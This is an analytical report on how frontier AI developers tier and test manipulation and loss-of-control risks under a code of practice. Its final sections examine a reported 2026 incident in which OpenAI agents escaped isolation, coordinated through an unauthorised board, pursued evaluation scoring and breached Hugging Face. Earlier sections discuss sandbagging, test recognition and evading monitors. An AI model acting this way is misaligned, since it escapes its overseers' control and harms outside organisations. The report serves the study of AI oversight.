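A signatory could build this into its tiers, for example by placing a model in a higher tier if, with safeguards off, it changes the minds of at least 3 percentage points more people than a named older model does in any of several tested settings. A model could also enter that tier if it uses manipulative techniques without instructions in more than 1% of conversations. The signatory would then account for reach in its risk scenarios and could update those figures from monitoring. The thresholds would be partly arbitrary at first, as in METR's eight-hour cyber tier, but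 an outside evaluator could at least check whether a model had crossed them.

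## How loss of control is tested and graded

Developers have done more to grade loss of control than manipulation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have tiers or levels for it, and METR's template offers two sample tiers. These tiers divide the risk differently and are mostly based on what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a real case to compare with both these tiers and the Code's definition of loss of control.

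### How developers word and divide the risk

OpenAI follows the Code most closely. Its Frontier Governance Framework uses the term "loss of control" and adopts the Code's three abilities (to direct, modify and shut down a model) almost unchanged. It adds two examples: a model that evades the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The list of crimes matches one in Californian law, which METR cites in the November 2025 version of its template. Including these crimes makes OpenAI's entry slightly wider than the Code's, since an agent could extort money while its operators were still able to switch it off.

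OpenAI's list of causes is shorter than the Code's. It includes misalignment, deception and self-improvement, but not self-replication, resistance to goal modification or power-seeking. Some of what is missing returns in the three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** The model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans. It deceives only in narrow situations where testers prompt it heavily.
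- **Tier 2:** The model roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks. It can also "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. One example is a model that acquires resources despite active countermeasures.

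Each tier combines skill at ordinary work with skill at evasion, but a model might match an expert programmer and still be very bad at hiding anything, or the reverse. The tier definitions do not make clear where such a model belongs. The higher tier is the cautious choice, because a model can get around a monitor without being good at everything. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

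The April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, tracks AI self-improvement, partly because it could create "new challenges for human control of AI systems". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI placed autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly in a test) in a separate group of research categories, which it understood less well or could not yet evaluate properly. The Code names self-replication as a possible cause of loss of control and counts sandbagging as deception, and its signatories have to consider both even if the tests for them are immature.

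*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, supports the framework's attention to misaligned models that a company uses internally. But it calls the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate and criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how sure it must be that safeguards work.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a category for "machine learning R&D and misalignment" instead of one for loss of control. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, contains one lower "tracked" level and two higher "critical" levels:

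- **Stealth and situational awareness (tracked):** The model can discover and use details of its surroundings and get around basic oversight. Without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".
- **Research acceleration (critical):** People have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates.
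- **Research automation (critical):** The model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that tries to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

A model reaches the tracked level if Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it would undermine human control. The company does not have to show that it would, which suits a risk for which a clean test result may be weak evidence of safety. The weakness of the acceleration level is that a model reaches it only after progress has already sped up. Alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, may partly compensate for this.

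Because Google DeepMind's framework combines misalignment with research ability, a model that is very good at evading its operators but mediocre at AI research can reach only the tracked level. It therefore never triggers the safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use) that the company requires at its critical levels. The Code treats automated AI research as only one of several possible causes of loss of control. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes the tracked levels as an improvement. Its main criticism is that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

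Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with the Californian law, covers "AI sabotage and loss of control" and has tiers for evaluating models' capabilities. Sabotage, which Anthropic adds to the Code's term, means that a model secretly damages the work it is supposed to do.

METR's template quotes the Code's entry on loss of control and offers two tiers, one for AI research and one for sabotage. In the August 2025 version, a model falls in the research tier if it succeeds half the time at realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours, or if it makes researchers more than twice as fast. The sabotage tier lists five outcomes within an AI company, such as a model copying its weights outside it, subverting monitoring or secretly making its successor misaligned. METR keeps the tiers separate because a model may be good at research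 but bad at sabotage, or vice versa.

| | Term for the risk | What the levels grade | What they leave out of the Code's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Loss of control | Capability | How often a model evades control unprompted; resistance to retraining |
| Google DeepMind | Machine learning R&D and misalignment | Capability, with propensity considered when judging the remaining risk | A critical level for evasion alone; resistance to retraining |
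| METR's template | Loss of control | Capability | How often a model attempts sabotage; loss of control over models that customers run |

Comparisons of Frameworks depend on which documents they use. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared the policies of five developers, including xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025, with the Code's rules on identifying risks. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it used their general safety policies, not the documents they wrote for legal purposes. Google DeepMind has since replaced the version of its policy that the paper covered.

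### Where propensity enters the decision

Google DeepMind considers a model's tendencies after the model has reached a level. It can accept the risk at the tracked level if safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or if the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm.

Assessing propensity along with capability is more informative than assessing capability alone, and the Chapter allows it. But under this approach, evidence about propensity can only make a capable model look safer. A model below the tracked capability level counts as acceptable whatever its tendencies, because it is assumed to lack the ability to cause serious harm. For a capable model, the company may rely on evidence of good behaviour, which a deceptive model would be best at producing.

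Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour to be in place before external release and high-risk internal use, but not before further development, where it relies on security measures. Under the Chapter, a signatory must also find the risk acceptable before continuing development. This difference in timing matters for a model that might escape while its developer is still testing it.

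In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said these safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It said the model had not demonstrated such autonomy. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) revisited the dispute after the Hugging Face breach, because the models involved had reportedly operated on their own for days.

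It is reasonable to worry more about a model with strong hacking skills if it can also work alone for a week. But if safeguards apply only when a model has shown both abilities, a weak test of either one can keep them from applying. A model may not have demonstrated autonomy only because nobody gave it a long enough task. The Chapter's safety margin has to allow for weak testing, so a signatory that argues its model has not demonstrated autonomy should be able to show how thoroughly it tested for it.

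### Testing the ingredients

Releasing a model to see whether it escapes would be irresponsible, so testers break the risk down into component abilities and test each one in a closed environment.

Self-replication might be divided into obtaining computing power, copying the weights and staying in operation unnoticed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model manages the first in 80% of trials, the second in 50% and the third in 10%. If the steps are independent, it completes all three in 4% of attempts (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1). If 100 agents each have an independent 4% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 98%. Real agents are unlikely to be independent, since the same safeguard may stop all of them, and agents that communicate can share whatever one of them finds. Testing a single agent is therefore a poor guide to what a large group can do.

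Tests of deception can measure either capability or propensity, depending on the instructions. OpenAI's first tier includes the capability to underperform subtly when told to, and its second includes the capability to insert flaws into software that expert reviewers miss. To measure propensity, testers would give the model an ordinary task in which cheating or concealment would be useful, and count how often it did either without encouragement. A Model Report should present both results together.

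The same applies to awareness of being tested. OpenAI's first tier covers a model that can recognise an evaluation if prompted. A model that does so unprompted is more worrying, and one that then changes its behaviour is more worrying still. Testers can look for such a change by running one version of a task that looks like a test and another that resembles normal use.

Many of these tests rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Reading it can reveal why a model did something, but only if the text reflects what drives the answer. METR advises developers not to train this reasoning to look well-behaved, because a model may then learn to write acceptable reasons without changing its conduct. It also advises against large-scale use of designs in which a model reasons in a form that people cannot read. The Chapter's examples of information that a signatory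 should give the AI Office include a model's reasoning becoming harder to read.

In its November 2025 template, METR suggests lighter tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, after each later phase of training, and before a model gets new tools or starts running significant internal operations. Testing before those last two changes is particularly useful for loss of control, because a harmless model may no longer be harmless once it can reach the internet.

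### When a model recognises the test

The most serious objection to all of these results is that a model may behave well because it knows it is being watched. If a model makes no attempt to evade control in 3,000 independent test runs, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence (roughly three divided by the number of runs). That limit applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in tests, and even then it allows for up to about 1,000 attempts across a million tasks.

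If the model recognised 90% of the runs as tests and adjusted its behaviour, only 300 runs are informative, and the upper limit rises to 1%, or 10,000 attempts in a million tasks. If it recognised every run, the result provides no evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

Elicitation is the most developed of the Chapter's three approaches. Testers can train the model further or give it better tools, and, where appropriate, they get access to its internal activity as well as its written answers. The Future of Life Institute's web edition lists several ways to show that a result is sound, such as repeating a test in different environments, inspecting the full record of what the model did, and measuring its ability to evade oversight.

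Extra training works better for testing a model's capabilities than its propensities. It can bring out an ability that the model was hiding, but it also somewhat changes the natural tendencies that testers want to measure. To test propensity, they have to make the test more realistic instead.

The Chapter also mentions "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. Signatories can use them to check their tests. If a signatory hides a deceptive tendency in ten models and its testers find seven, it learns that its tests can miss about three in ten flaws of that kind. This is far better than assuming that the tests work, though flaws that arise by accident may be harder to find.

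The second answer is the safety margin, which may reflect how accurate similar assessments were in the past. No margin can make up for a test that the model always recognises, but a margin gives signatories a reason to treat a doubtful case as though the model had reached the higher tier. OpenAI takes this precaution with some thresholds, and also treats a model's test performance as a lower bound on its capabilities.

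By definition, monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion by a model in OpenAI's third tier, so no ordinary test could confirm that a model had reached it. OpenAI would have to infer this from other evidence, such as the model's general ability or a failure to rule out the tier.

The third answer is to use outside evaluators, who bring tests that the developer did not design and have less reason to want a good result. Their independence mainly reduces the risk of biased testing. It helps less with a deceptive model, which might recognise their tests as easily as the developer's own.

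Together, these measures make test results usable for judging what a model can do. The results are weaker support for a claim that a capable model will not misbehave, so a signatory that makes this claim should have containment that works even if the claim is wrong.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in July 2026 several of its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was the main cause. OpenAI says the models communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, and it describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

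OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day and later brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour.

According to METR's report of 26 August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

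That finding complicates the usual objection that a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. These agents apparently behaved worse because the test gave them a score to pursue. It would be risky for a developer to assume that the behaviour would disappear in normal use, since customers also give agents targets to meet.

### Did people lose control?

The Code's three abilities give different answers.

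| Ability | Reasons to say that people lost it | Reasons to say that they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The agents left their assigned tasks and attacked an outside company | OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and was testing the agents' hacking skills |
| Modify | A model that evades isolation might also evade correction | The actions that OpenAI summarised concern access and communication, not resistance to retraining |
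| Shut down | OpenAI could not stop an attack that it did not know its agents were carrying out | It moved to contain the agents once it had identified them |

There is a strong case that the agents were outside human direction. Reduced safeguards explain why they were willing to hack, but OpenAI had also tried to confine them, and they escaped. Being told to attack a practice target did not give them permission to attack a real company.

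Whether operators lost the ability to shut down the model depends on whether an ability counts when nobody knows they need to use it. A sensible reading of "reliably" suggests that it does not. An operator who learns of an attack from its victim could have shut the model down but did not know to do so, and therefore lacked reliable control. There is little sign that operators lost the ability to modify the model.

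The loss of control lasted at least the two or three days of the attack. If it is counted until OpenAI identified its agents, it lasted about nine days, and probably slightly longer, because the agents must have left their isolation before they reached Hugging Face. It was therefore temporary and partial, which the Code's definition covers.

The signatories commit to managing risks during development. That commitment is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the Chapter, which could hold that the people at OpenAI lost control of something that is not yet "a model" because the main model was for internal research only.

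Anthropic's incidents fit the definition less well. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that three Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. If the staff set the boundaries wrongly, the models may have attacked targets that appeared to be permitted. That looks more like a mistake by the staff than a loss of the ability to direct the models. The delay in noticing the breaches is harder to excuse. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations went back to April, but Anthropic disclosed the breaches only on 30 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic found the evidence after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

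### Did it reach systemic scale?

A loss of control is a systemic risk only if it meets the conditions in Article 3(65). The breach plausibly meets the condition on capabilities, since older models could hardly have coordinated hundreds of agents in an attack like this.

The condition on impact is more doubtful. The agents compromised parts of two companies' systems for a limited time, which is serious for those companies but not obviously significant for the Union market. The choice of victim matters for the final condition because many developers download models from Hugging Face. An intruder that altered a popular model could have affected products across the value chain, although gaining access that could be used to spread harm is different from spreading it.

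On balance, the breach was a loss of control that probably fell short of systemic scale. It is still relevant to the specified risk, which covers what could happen as well as what has happened, because it shows that frontier agents can get past a developer's isolation measures, cooperate in large numbers and go unidentified for days. A signatory that still describes such a scenario as purely theoretical would need to explain why its own containment is better.

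The Commission held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, and one official thinks the Act can apply to such escapes, but neither is a decision that the breach met the Code's definition.

At least one of the models involved in the breach seems to have reached Google DeepMind's tracked level, because it got around basic oversight and made use of its surroundings. Its tier in OpenAI's scheme is less clear. The second tier covers models that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring, but they must also evade detection reliably across several evaluation methods, which one incident cannot establish. OpenAI promised in its document that models would be "sandboxed" by default, with restricted outgoing connections, so the breach is clearer evidence about its safeguards than about the model's tier.

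OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the breach and signs that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" cyber threshold as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Axios reports that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web notes that in July the company had dissolved the team responsible for that document.

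Other signatories may also have to respond. Under Measure 1.3 of the Chapter, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can be grounds for reassessing a signatory's Framework if it suggests that the signatory's own risks are no longer acceptable. A company that tests comparable agents behind comparable barriers would find it hard to argue that the breach of Hugging Face had no bearing on its own risks.
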